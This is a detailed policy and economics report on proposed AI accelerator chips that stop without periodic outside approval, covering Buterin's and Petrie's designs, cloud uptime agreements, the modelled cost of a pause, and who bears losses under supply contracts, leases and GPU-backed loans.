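# Would buyers and cloud operators accept AI chips that stop without periodic outside approval?

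## What would a buyer of such a chip be agreeing to?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the heavy parallel arithmetic behind modern AI. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known examples, and Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Developers need tens of thousands of these chips at once to train a leading model, and very few companies can make them, so some researchers want to use the chips as a point of control. Manufacturers would build remotely disableable chips, which are accelerators that stop or slow sharply unless they keep receiving approvals from an outside party. An approval, which some papers call a licence, is a cryptographically signed message that lets a chip run for a set time or amount of work. A key holder is a body whose signature the approval needs.

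No such chip is on general sale. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveyed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and listed off-switches inside the chip among those that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The survey cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop controls of this kind, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Nvidia, the largest seller, has said publicly that it will not build kill switches. So no buyer has ever accepted or refused such a chip, and evidence about how buyers would behave has to come from comparable products and contracts.

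### Who buys accelerators

Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. They made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to a figure cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). A rule aimed at accelerators could therefore leave phones, cars and laptops alone.

The biggest customers are the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud operators. McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute*, which counts Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta as hyperscalers, puts their combined capital spending for 2026 at over $700 billion, most of it for AI. Hyperscalers use some of their computing capacity themselves and rent out the rest. Specialist clouds such as CoreWeave buy accelerators mainly to rent them out, and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of what they use. Chip owners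 seem to have little room for lost revenue. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that through 2030 the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure and take in only $3.6 trillion of related revenue. An owner who already doubts that the chips will pay for themselves can't easily accept another risk that they will sit idle.

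Other companies, from banks to drug makers, mostly rent from cloud operators, though some own servers. Governments also buy chips for national laboratories, defence and, increasingly, computing centres meant to serve a whole country. A sovereign buyer is a government, or a body acting for one, that buys for national use.

Often one party accepts the chip's terms and another suffers when the chip stops. A cloud operator has a contract with the chip maker, and the customer has one with the operator. The key holder, who can stop the chip, may have no contract with either the operator or the customer.

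### Buterin's pause button

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a version that would bind every industrial buyer at once. In his January 2025 blog post *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he preferred to begin with legal liability for harm done by AI. He would turn to the chips if he became convinced that something more "muscular" was necessary. The aim would be to make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90–99% for one to two years at a critical period, to give humanity time to prepare.

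The scheme covers industrial-scale AI hardware but not consumer devices. Each covered machine would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives all three required signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The same signatures would work on every machine, so the key holders would have no practical way to keep one running without keeping all of them running. As an optional safeguard, Buterin suggests that the hardware could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would presumably stop anyone from giving them privately to a favoured user.

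The 90–99% refers to the world's computing power, not the speed of an individual chip. A covered accelerator that misses its signatures stops completely, while laptops, small servers and anything else outside the scheme keep running. Because all three bodies must sign, any one of them can stop every covered machine by doing nothing. An owner would depend on 156 on-time signatures a year. The chip responds in the same way to a pause, in which a key holder deliberately stops computation by withholding approval, and a lapse, which is an unintended gap caused, for example, by a failure of the key holder's systems.

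Buterin thinks the all-or-nothing design protects against abuse, because a signature that works on every chip or none makes it hard to exempt anyone. He expects a shutdown that rests on law alone to invite exemptions, especially for armed forces. He also thinks the nuisance of going online every week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumer hardware. For buyers, his most important claim is that until a crisis comes, "merely having the capability to soft-pause would cause little harm to developers."

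Whether anyone would willingly buy these chips depends largely on whether Buterin's claim is true, and he asserts it without much argument. The claim covers only the time before a pause, and he mentions developers but not the cloud operators who own many of the chips or the lenders who help pay for them. A buyer commits money before any pause, knowing that one may come. If an accelerator works for five years, a pause of one to two years would use up 20–40% of its working life.

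Buterin repeated the idea on X in December 2025, in a reply to the US senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted a moratorium on building AI data centres (Basu, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*). He argued for preparing a pause button instead, again with a 90–99% cut, and for treating very large data centres differently from small ones. When a critic called the plan naive without military enforcement, Buterin answered, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, that it was daunting but less difficult than other kinds of pause, because the hardware enforces it and people take the critical decisions before the dangerous period begins. If those decisions come early, buyers give much of their consent at the point of purchase, when they can still choose something else. *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, published by EconoTimes in December 2026,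 summarises a newer essay of his that argues in general terms for cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight; the summary does not mention the chips.

### How an approval would work inside the chip

Buterin's post is a sketch. Most of the engineering work is on offline licensing, so called because the chip needs no permanent connection and an approval can reach it by any route, even by email to the owner. O'Gara and colleagues divide it into the licence, a meter that counts the chip's work, and a throttle that cuts performance when the licence runs out. They point to one similar commercial product, Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences that unlock extra functions on a processor. In that case the seller controls the licences and wants the customer to keep computing.

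The researcher James Petrie has worked out a design in some detail. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would scatter thousands of small circuits, or security blocks, across an accelerator. Each one controls a piece of logic that the chip cannot do without, such as a switch that routes data. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a chip with 80 billion transistors, so lost silicon is not a serious objection for a buyer. Each block goes through the same cycle:

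1. The block generates a 128-bit random number, and the chip passes it to the key holder, most likely through the chip's owner.
2. The key holder signs the number with a private key and sends back the result, which is the approval.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its own circuitry. If the signature is genuine, a counter in the block, the usage allowance, rises by a set amount.
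4. Every operation that the block lets through lowers the allowance by one.
5. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls, and the chip can no longer compute properly until a new approval arrives.

The random number ensures that an approval works only once. Petrie chose a dead man's switch, which halts the chip when approvals stop arriving, because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip that someone has hidden and disconnected. As a result, a broken network link will eventually halt an honest owner's chip, just as an order to stop would.

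The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie suggests approvals that last for days, so that an owner has time to repair a lost connection, but the extra time helps only if the chip stays on. After a power cut or ordinary maintenance, the chip does nothing until the key holder answers a new request, so a data centre that restores its electricity within minutes could still be waiting for approval.

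An earlier design, in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), makes restarts less disruptive. It puts the mechanism in firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs a chip. Each approval is a small file that names one device, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles. The paper's example grants 10^15 cycles, which is six to eight days of running at the 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second typical of data-centre GPUs. Switching the chip off forfeits whatever remains of the current approval, but the chip could store several unused ones and open the next when it restarts, without waiting for anyone. A regulator would hold the key. Petrie says the chip maker might distribute the files but should not decide who gets them, because he sees a conflict of interest.

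The firmware version could also affect people who already own accelerators, because an ordinary chip could be updated after purchase so that it can be disabled. Petrie estimated that an update could bring the mechanism to chips already sold, perhaps within a year, and judged from public documents that the H100 has the necessary security features. Governments might compel owners to install the update, or make it a condition of favourable treatment under export rules or of keeping the warranty.

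### The terms that matter

The cryptography matters less to a buyer than a few terms that would normally appear in a contract. The three designs specify some of these terms and leave others undefined.

| Term | Buterin, weekly signatures | Petrie, firmware version | Petrie, embedded off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the keys? | Three international bodies, all of which must sign | One or more regulators | Open; perhaps domestic regulators or countries in a treaty |
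| How long does an approval last? | One week | A set number of clock cycles | A set number of operations, enough for days |
| What happens when it runs out? | Full stop | Full stop | Full stop |
| Can key holders single out one customer? | No | Yes, by device | Yes, by not answering that owner's requests |
| Is there compensation or appeal? | None described | None described | None described |

More key holders do not automatically make a buyer safer. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares a related scheme, in which several parties must all approve a large training run before it starts, to "distributing a veto". The comparison fits Buterin's three-of-three rule well, because no body can authorise computation alone and each can halt everything. Petrie mentions a looser rule, in which approval from a fraction of the approved regulators,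 such as two-thirds, would be enough. If two signatures out of three were enough, the chips would keep running if any one key holder failed, but a pause would need two of them to withhold approval. Ansari lists as an open question for schemes with several parties what should happen when a signatory fails to respond, and a buyer would want an answer before agreeing to buy. In the embedded design, the public key is part of the circuit, so an owner who lost confidence in the key holder could not switch the chip to another.

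Proposals for how long an approval should last range from a minute to about a month. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that each data-centre chip could require a message every minute. Petrie's calculations for the embedded design use two approvals a day in one place and one a day in another, and a variant without cryptography would need them about once a month. With one-minute approvals, a brief network fault would cause an outage. Monthly approvals would outlast almost any fault, but they would also let computation continue for weeks after a key holder had decided to stop it. An operator would also want to know how early the chip accepts a renewal. If approvals last a week but the chip accepts the next one only in the final hour of the current one, the operator has just that hour to repair a fault before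 the chip stops.

Some versions slow the chip instead of stopping it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) allows for either a shutdown or a severe slowdown once a chip has used up its budget. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which GPUs fall back to 1% of their performance. At that speed a day's work takes more than three months, so paying customers would see little difference from a full stop. The operator might still benefit, because a slowed chip could perhaps save the state of an unfinished training run and answer diagnostic checks.

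A buyer's risk depends partly on whether approval can be withheld from a single customer. Petrie's firmware design allows this, partly so that a regulator can stop renewing approvals for stolen or smuggled chips without affecting anyone else. But a lawful owner could also lose the use of its chips through a clerical error, a sanctions dispute or a quarrel with the government that holds the key, while competitors carry on. Buterin's common signature removes that danger, but a stop would hit every covered machine in the world at once, leaving no spare capacity to rent. Some buyers might well prefer this, because their rivals inside the scheme would be stopped too. The common signature also only needs to be sent to the chip, whereas Petrie's embedded design sends about 10 kilobytes of random numbers out of it, which he concedes may worry operators of data centres deliberately kept off the internet.

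The proposals set no terms for compensation or appeal. Petrie's 2025 paper leaves how key holders decide out of scope, and O'Gara and colleagues call the issuing of licences primarily a policy question. It is fair for engineers to leave these questions to others, but as a result a buyer can learn in detail how the chip would stop, and nothing about who would pay for the idle time or how fast anyone would correct a mistaken refusal.

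### Switches and checks of other kinds

An off-switch that the owner controls is a much smaller thing to accept. Companies can already cut the power to their servers or disconnect them from the network; Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that locally this is "probably technically trivial". The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill that was still in committee in September 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their own products, but the developers would control its use. Cloud operators routinely suspend customers' accounts, so companies that rent accelerators already accept that someone else can cut them off, though the operator is a supplier that has a contract with them and an interest in being paid.

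Another recent proposal would restrict what a chip can do instead of requiring regular approvals. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) proposes that manufacturers stop making chips for training AI and build "inference-only" chips that can run only approved models. A buyer would give up flexibility from the first day but would not risk the chip stopping because an approval failed to arrive.

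Location verification, the subject of the Chip Security Act introduced in the US Congress in 2025, checks where a chip is but cannot stop it. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its own private key, and the server times the exchange. The delay gives an estimate of the distance between them, and estimates from several servers narrow down the chip's position. Ansari considers the software version achievable in the near term and cites an estimated cost of under $1 million over several years. If a check fails, the regulator learns that something may be wrong, but the chip keeps running. Location verification could easily be extended to stop chips, however. Ansari also describes "region locking", which disables a chip if nobody can verify its location. An owner who accepted that would depend on the checking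 servers much as the owner of Petrie's chip depends on the key holder.

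## What would a shutdown cost, and could uptime still be promised?

A lapse in approval might last minutes, hours or a few days, and cloud operators already have standard terms for outages of that length. A pause of one to two years would outlast some contracts, so its cost has to be calculated differently.

### What cloud operators promise now

A service-level agreement is the part of a cloud contract that promises a level of uptime. A provider that misses that level usually gives the customer a service credit, which is a discount on the bill. AWS's *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* (2022) covers EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers, including those with GPUs. It promises a higher level of uptime to customers who spread their servers over two or more separate sites than it does for a single server. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine Service Level Agreement (SLA)* and Microsoft's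 (2025) terms for its online services have much the same structure. CoreWeave (2022), a specialist GPU cloud, promises less uptime and gives smaller credits in its standard terms.

| Operator | Monthly uptime, several sites | Monthly uptime, single server or region | Credit, rising as uptime falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 99.99% | 99.5% | 10%, 30%, 100% of the bill |
| Google Cloud | 99.99% | 99.9% for most types | 10%, 25%, 100% |
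| Microsoft | 99.99% | 99.9% with premium disks | 10%, 25%, 100% |
| CoreWeave | 99.9% | 99% | 10%, 25%, 50% |

Most of these promises cover servers in general, but Google Cloud's *Cloud Run Service Level Agreement (SLA)* covers GPUs specifically. For Cloud Run, which runs customers' software on demand, it promises 99.9% uptime for GPUs with a backup in another zone and 99.5% for those without.

In a 30-day month, 99.99% uptime allows 4.3 minutes of downtime, 99.9% allows 43 minutes, 99.5% allows 3.6 hours, and 99% allows 7.2 hours. A chip that sat idle for a week because one weekly signature never came would be up for 76.7% of the month, which is low enough for the largest credit at all four operators.

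If uptime is averaged over many years, one missed week every 19 years would use up all the downtime that a 99.9% average allows. For 99.99%, the limit is one week every 192 years. Buterin's scheme needs 156 signatures a year, so if each missed signature stopped the chips for a full week, the key holders could miss no more than about one in 3,000 and still average 99.9%. The requirement is much looser if a late signature restarts the chips as soon as it arrives, since the key holders could then be 12 hours late once every 500 days and still average 99.9%.

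If approvals are very short, the key holders' uptime also limits the chip's. If a chip needs a fresh signature every minute from each of three bodies, and each body's systems work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the chip can run only about 99.7% of the time. That is about 130 minutes of downtime a month, in addition to any caused by faults in the data centre.

Operators can offer 99.99% uptime across several sites because separate sites rarely fail together. If two sites each work 99.5% of the time and fail independently, both will be down at once only 0.0025% of the time. A key holder that both sites depend on removes that protection. If its failures stop the chips 0.1% of the time, adding sites cannot raise the customer's uptime above 99.9%. Remotely disableable chips would therefore most undermine the highest uptime promise in the table.

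### Would a missed approval count as downtime?

A chip that stopped because it lacked an approval might not count as downtime under the present wording of uptime agreements. AWS treats a server as unavailable only when it has "no external connectivity". Microsoft also measures whether the virtual machine can send and receive network traffic, and Google Cloud and CoreWeave count a lost connection or lost access to stored data. An accelerator is one component of a server, so if it stopped, the server's ordinary processor and network card could keep working. The customer could still log in, but the machine could no longer do the job it was rented for. None of the four definitions, read literally, covers this. A chip that slowed to 1% of its speed would be even less likely to qualify, since Microsoft expressly excludes slowdowns that stop short of unavailability.

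All four operators exclude causes outside their reasonable control from their uptime promises, and a failure inside a key holder's systems would normally be such a cause. Google Cloud and CoreWeave also exclude errors that result from third-party hardware or software. Read literally, that would cover a lock inside an Nvidia chip, though perhaps not one inside a TPU that Google designed. Microsoft lists "government action" among its examples of causes outside its control, which fits a regulator's deliberate refusal better than a crash of the regulator's server.

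The operator would have a weaker excuse if it caused the lapse itself. In Petrie's embedded design, requests and approvals most likely pass through the chip's owner, so an operator could lose an approval through its own faulty software. A customer could also argue in court that the operator chose to buy chips it knew depended on somebody else, and that a prudent operator would have kept some ordinary chips in reserve. Standard terms favour the operator, so a customer who wanted protection would probably have to negotiate a clause that named missed approvals.

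So an operator could go on advertising 99.99% uptime, but the figure would exclude shutdowns caused by a lapse in approval. Operators have a strong reason to keep excluding them. If a missed week did count, an operator on AWS's terms would owe each affected customer a full month's charges. If the lapse hit every customer at once, it would owe about a twelfth of the year's revenue.

A key holder could make its own uptime promise. Nvidia's service-level agreement for its cloud services is a partial precedent, because it includes the company's attestation service, which checks cryptographic evidence that a chip and its software are genuine (NVIDIA, 2025). But Nvidia sells to the people who rely on that service. An international body with no paying customers couldn't compensate users by discounting their bills, so it would need to back its promise with some other penalty.

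### What credits leave out

Even a full credit covers only the customer's computing bill. Suppose a company pays $60,000 a month for GPU servers and takes in $1 million a month from the product that runs on them. A missed week costs it about $233,000 in sales. AWS's top credit would return $60,000 and CoreWeave's $30,000, both as reductions in later bills, which are worth little to a customer who has decided to leave. Microsoft states that credits do not compensate for lost revenue. Spheron, which sells GPU cloud services, quotes a similar clause from its competitor Nebius that makes credits the only remedy, and points out that a customer can't separately claim the cost of a stalled training run.

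The contracts that the largest customers negotiate don't cover these losses either. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, lets CoreWeave suspend service for as long as a regulator's legally binding demand requires. OpenAI normally pays no fees for the suspended service, but it loses whatever it would have earned from the chips. Neither company can recover lost revenue from the other, with a few exceptions such as gross negligence.

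### Training runs and live services

A training run can last weeks or months, so the developer saves its state at intervals in files called checkpoints. After an ordinary breakdown, the run goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. With 10,000 chips and a checkpoint every hour, an unexpected ten-minute stop wastes on average half an hour of work, or 5,000 chip-hours, in addition to the ten minutes themselves and the time it takes to reload the model and check the machines.

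Unlike a breakdown, an approval's expiry is known in advance, so the operator could save a checkpoint just before the deadline and lose almost no work. The chips would still sit idle. A week's stop on 10,000 chips is 1.68 million chip-hours, over 300 times the work lost in the unexpected stop above. For training, a lapse would mainly cause delay, and how much that matters depends on whether competitors are delayed too.

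Training is also vulnerable if each chip needs its own approval, as in both of Petrie's designs. Chips in a large run typically exchange results at every step, so one stopped chip can hold up all the others. If each chip had a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of missing its approval, a run on 10,000 chips would face nearly a 10% chance each day that at least one stopped. Operators already keep spare machines for breakdowns, which would limit the harm from isolated failures but wouldn't help if the key holder's whole system went down.

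A live service, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, loses much less work when it stops, because most requests take seconds or minutes. But it can't make up the lost time later, because a customer who needed an answer on Tuesday has usually done without it or bought it elsewhere by Thursday. Some customers never come back, so the provider also loses their future payments.

A provider would lose fewer customers under Buterin's common signature, because its competitors in the scheme would stop too. The outage would be worse for the customers, who would lose their main and backup suppliers at the same time.

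### The expected cost of a pause

A simple model gives a rough idea of what a pause would cost. Suppose a chip earns the same amount each year for five years and is then worthless. Each year, a pause begins with probability h, and there is at most one pause in the chip's life. The pause removes 95% of the chip's earnings for a year and a half. Both figures are roughly in the middle of Buterin's ranges.

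A pause that begins with at least 18 months of the chip's life left costs 0.95 × 1.5 = 1.425 years of earnings, or 28.5% of the five-year total. A later pause costs less because the chip's life would end before the pause did. Averaged over all possible starting dates, the loss is about 24% of the total. At h = 1%, the chance that a pause begins within the five years is 4.9%, so the expected loss is 4.9% × 24%, or about 1.2% of five-year earnings.

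This shortcut slightly understates the loss at higher values of h, because the first pause is then more likely to come early. Treating h as a constant rate gives the exact result:

expected loss = (0.95 ÷ 5) × [1.5 − (e^(−3.5h) − e^(−5h)) ÷ h]

The square bracket is the expected number of years spent in a pause. The 3.5 is the latest time, in years, that a pause can start and still finish within the chip's life.

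| Yearly chance of a pause (h) | Chance that one begins within five years | Expected loss, as a share of lifetime earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 22% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 39% | 10% |

By the same measure, lapses look cheap if they are rare. Losing one week in ten years costs owners 0.2% of earnings. A careless key holder who caused a lost week every year could cost them 1.9%, more than a 1% yearly risk of a deliberate pause would.

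### A megawatt in late 2026

Rental prices have moved sharply in 2026. Early in the year, GPUs were so scarce that SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster to buying drugs. By the end of November, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX had cut the rent on its Nvidia Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, presumably per chip per hour. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

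At $11 an hour, a chip that never stood idle would bring in about $480,000 over five years, but owners can't count on that price for the chip's whole life. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared contracts by annual revenue per megawatt of data-centre capacity. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months pay about $40 million, while contracts of five years or more pay between a quarter and just under half of that. For example, the five-year figures for two data-centre operators are $9.7 million for IREN, paid by Microsoft, and an average of $13.45 million for Nscale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost of building at about $50 million a megawatt.

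At Nscale's average price, a megawatt earns $67.3 million in five years. That is $17.3 million more than Huang's figure for the cost of building it, before the owner pays for electricity, staff and interest. The expected loss from a pause is $0.8 million at h = 1% (5% of that margin), $3.7 million at 5% (21%) and $6.6 million at 10% (38%). A pause with at least 18 months of the chips' life remaining would cost $19.2 million, more than the whole margin.

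The price in IREN's contract with Microsoft leaves a smaller margin. Five years of revenue come to $48.5 million, which is less than Huang's figure for construction. That revenue exceeds the low end of Cape Fear Advisors' range of building costs, about $43 million, by $5.5 million, and an h of 5% would take nearly half of that margin. An owner with a contract at that price would have to charge more or pay less for the chips to absorb the risk.

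### How much the assumptions matter

Rents usually fall as newer chips arrive. If a chip's earnings drop by 25% a year, the expected loss at h = 5% falls from 5.5% to 4.9%, because the owner earns more of the money before a pause is likely to have begun. But possible losses vary more. A pause that began on the day of purchase would cost the owner 44% of lifetime earnings, while one that began 18 months before the chip's retirement would cost 16%.

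The expected loss depends little on a chip's useful life, because a shorter-lived chip is exposed to the risk of a pause for less time but loses a larger share of its earnings if one happens. With a useful life of three years instead of five, the expected loss at h = 5% is 5.0%, and a full pause would take 47.5% of the chip's lifetime earnings. The calculation assumes that the chip ages while it is switched off. If a pause also delayed the design and manufacture of newer chips, the old ones might stay useful for longer, and owners would recover some of the lost income later.

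A covered chip would stop altogether, so the 95% figure is slightly too low. Counting the loss as 100% raises each result by about a twentieth, for example from 5.5% to 5.7%.

Debt matters far more. If the owner of the same megawatt borrowed $40 million of the $50 million at 10% interest, with equal yearly payments over five years, the payments would come to about $10.6 million a year. That would leave $2.9 million of Nscale's average revenue for everything else. During an 18-month pause the owner would owe $15.8 million and take in $1 million, a shortfall slightly larger than the amount left over from five uninterrupted years. The expected loss of 5.5% is the same as for an owner with no debt, so it doesn't reflect the risk of bankruptcy. The indebted owner is unlikely to survive until the chips restart unless the lender agrees to wait.

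Scarcity could offset losses for owners whose machines kept running. With 95% of computing power gone, rents for the remainder would presumably soar. An owner with 5% of its capacity outside the scheme would earn half its normal income if rents rose tenfold, and all of it if they rose twentyfold. Owners whose chips were all inside the scheme would gain nothing, and the higher rents would go to those who had bought other chips. Scarcity would also help little if a key holder stopped just one customer, because rents across the market would hardly move.

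Finally, there is no track record from which to estimate h. A buyer who estimates it at 1% would want a discount of about 1.2% of lifetime earnings, while one who estimates it at 10% would want about 10%. A seller who offered everyone a 5% discount would attract the buyers who least expected a pause and lose the rest. A frightened enough government could also order data centres to close whatever hardware they contained, so buyers should count only the extra risk of a stop that the chip adds. However, a pause would probably come when AI was advancing fastest and computing power was most valuable, so the lost months could be worth more than average ones.

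### Is the harm before a pause small?

Buterin claimed that having the ability to pause would do developers little harm. The figures support this at a yearly risk of 1%, because the expected loss of 1.2% is small compared with the 29% cut in SpaceX's rents, and owners who rent out chips on short contracts already face price swings of that size. His claim is easier to defend for developers than for owners, because a developer that rents on terms like OpenAI's stops paying when a regulator's order stops the service, although it still loses its own sales.

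The claim gets weaker as h rises, and the case for building a pause button gives buyers a reason to think that h is not tiny. A one-in-five chance of needing the button within five years corresponds to an h of about 4.5%. If buyers accepted that estimate and expected the key holders to act, the expected loss would be about 5% of a chip's lifetime earnings. For the megawatt at Nscale's price, that is $3.3 million, or nearly a fifth of the margin over building costs. The owner would have to allow for this loss when buying the chips.

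## Who would bear the loss under supply contracts, leases and loans?

When an approval fails to arrive, for example because one key holder has not signed, the chips stop and their owner, such as a cloud operator, loses income at once. How much of that loss the owner can pass on depends on the contracts it has already signed with suppliers, customers and lenders.

### The key holder, the chip maker and the server builder

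The operator has no contract with the key holder, so it could bring a claim against the key holder only under the law or treaty that establishes the scheme.

The chip maker is easier to pursue but owes very little. A warranty covers defects, and a chip that stops without an approval is working as designed. A lock that rejected a genuine approval would be defective, but the usual remedy is modest. For the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, Nvidia offers only repair or replacement and excludes lost profits and the cost of substitute products. A replacement chip would also need approvals. Nvidia's general warranty terms cap its total liability at the price of the product. The largest buyers may have negotiated better terms, since an individual sales agreement overrides Nvidia's standard conditions of sale.

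Companies such as Dell and Supermicro buy the chips and sell complete servers. They have little reason to promise an operator more than Nvidia has promised them, and they can't issue an approval. An operator that wanted a supplier to share the loss would have to negotiate that before buying, which is difficult when chips are scarce.

### The cloud operator and the AI developer

Large AI developers reserve computing capacity for years at a time. Three agreements between OpenAI and CoreWeave are worth up to $22.4 billion in total, according to Signal Integrity Journal's *CoreWeave Expands Agreement with OpenAI by up to $6.5B*. Such contracts are often take-or-pay, so the customer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. This protects the operator if the customer no longer wants the capacity, but it doesn't normally require the customer to pay for machines that can't run.

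CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta, disclosed in securities filings, both let it suspend service when a government body demands it. But OpenAI's contract requires the demand to come from an agency with oversight authority over CoreWeave, and an international key holder might not qualify. A domestic regulator that simply failed to sign an approval would not have made a demand at all.

CoreWeave would then have to rely on force majeure, the clause that excuses a party from events outside its control. The clause in OpenAI's contract lists government actions, telecommunication outages and similar events. As with a suspension, OpenAI pays nothing while the service is down, so CoreWeave would start losing that revenue at once. After 30 days, OpenAI may cancel the affected order and recover any unused prepayment. The Meta contract, signed in December 2023, covers acts of government and disruptions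 involving hardware or software outside CoreWeave's control. Meta would bear the first part of the loss, because it must keep paying until the event has lasted for a set period, the length of which is redacted in the published copy.

Meta and OpenAI normally couldn't recover their own lost sales from CoreWeave, and users of their products would receive service credits at most.

The OpenAI contract would also make it hard for CoreWeave to introduce these chips quietly. CoreWeave may substitute similar hardware only if the change doesn't harm performance or availability or make the service less suitable. It also needs OpenAI's written consent to alter the technical specification. A chip that depends on outside signatures is arguably less available. The same objection could apply to a firmware update that added a lock to chips already in use.

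Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* describes a $6.3 billion take-or-pay arrangement under which Nvidia must pay until April 2032 for capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. This is a precedent for a chip maker taking on some of its customer's commercial risk, though Nvidia would presumably refuse to pay for chips that no longer work.

### Why foreseeability matters

Anyone who signs a contract for chips that can be disabled remotely knows that the chips can stop, so nobody can easily claim afterwards that a shutdown was a surprise. New York law governs both CoreWeave contracts, and New York courts read force majeure clauses narrowly. In *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets* (1987), a roller-skating rink operator could no longer obtain the liability insurance that its lease required. The state's highest court refused to excuse the operator because the lease's force majeure clause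 did not mention insurance and the operator could have foreseen the problem and guarded against it when it signed.

OpenAI's contract ends its list of excuses with "any other similar unforeseeable event". A court could read "similar" to mean that the named events must be unforeseeable too. CoreWeave would answer that the list includes government actions without any such condition. A deliberate refusal by a US regulator fits that wording fairly well, but a crash of the regulator's server or a refusal by an international body that belongs to no government fits it less well. CoreWeave would have a stronger case against Meta, whose contract doesn't use the word "unforeseeable".

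Timing matters in the same way for a change-in-law clause, which sets out who pays when a new rule makes a contract more expensive or impossible to perform. Such a clause could help an owner of ordinary GPUs if a government later forced it to install Petrie's firmware lock. It would do little for an owner who bought chips with the lock built in, because the key holder would be using a power that already existed. CoreWeave's main agreements with OpenAI and Meta contain no clause that raises the operator's fees after a change in the law. But CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), for a $3.1 billion loan secured on GPUs, lets the lenders claim compensation from the borrower if a new law or treaty raises their costs.

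The parties would therefore need a clause written for these chips. It would have to settle at least these points:

1. A stoppage is any period in which the chips can't run because an approval has expired. The contract distinguishes a lapse, a pause, a refusal aimed at one owner, and a failure by the operator to request an approval or pass it on.
2. The operator bears the cost of stoppages that it causes. In other cases the customer keeps paying for an agreed number of hours or days, so that the two share the cost of a short stoppage.
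3. A long stoppage extends the contract by the same length of time, unless the chips are by then too old to be worth renting.
4. Neither side may cancel until the stoppage has lasted for an agreed period. If that period is 30 days, as in OpenAI's contract, every customer could leave in the second month of a pause.
5. The operator requests approvals early, stores spare ones if the design allows it, and warns customers before an approval expires so that they can save their work.
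6. When approvals resume, the operator restarts its customers' machines in an agreed order.
7. The operator's lenders and equipment lessors accept the same definition of a stoppage and the same waiting period.

An operator would probably find lenders and lessors the hardest to persuade, because their usual terms require it to pay in all circumstances.

### Equipment leases

Some operators lease servers from a finance company instead of buying them. These leases usually include a "hell-or-high-water" clause, which requires the lessee to pay every instalment whatever happens to the equipment. The finance company reasons that it only provided the money, while the lessee chose the servers and can pursue the manufacturer if they fail. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted with variations, has a similar rule. Under section 2A-407, a business that has accepted equipment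 under a finance lease must generally keep paying even if the equipment doesn't work.

Suppose an operator leases servers for $1 million a month and rents them to a customer on OpenAI's terms. During an 18-month pause, the operator would owe the finance company $18 million, and the customer would owe the operator nothing. The operator's only good chance to object to the lock would be before it accepted delivery.

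The finance company also bears some risk, because it usually expects to sell the servers or lease them again when the first lease ends. If the lease ended during a pause, the company would get back machines that nobody could use.

### Loans secured on GPUs

Between March and August 2026, CoreWeave arranged three loans totaling up to $14.2 billion, secured on GPUs and customer contracts. The March loan was the first GPU-backed loan to receive an investment-grade credit rating, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised on it. Interest on the loans is tied to SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing in dollars, except on part of the March loan, which has a fixed rate.

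| Loan | Size | Interest | Repayment due | Customer contracts behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | SOFR + 2.25 points, or about 5.9% fixed | March 2032 | Last as long as the loan |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | SOFR + 4.5 points | After about 5.5 years | Last as long as the loan |
| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | SOFR + 5.5 points | September 2031 | About three years on average |

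Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Secures $8.5B for AI Cloud Expansion* gives the terms of the March loan, and The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) gives those of the August loan. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) attributes the shorter customer contracts in August to lenders' confidence in long-term demand for GPUs. The lenders still charged a percentage point more than in May. Market conditions may explain part of the difference, but lenders would probably also charge extra for chips that an outsider could stop. An extra percentage point on the $3.1 billion loan would cost the borrower $31 million a year.

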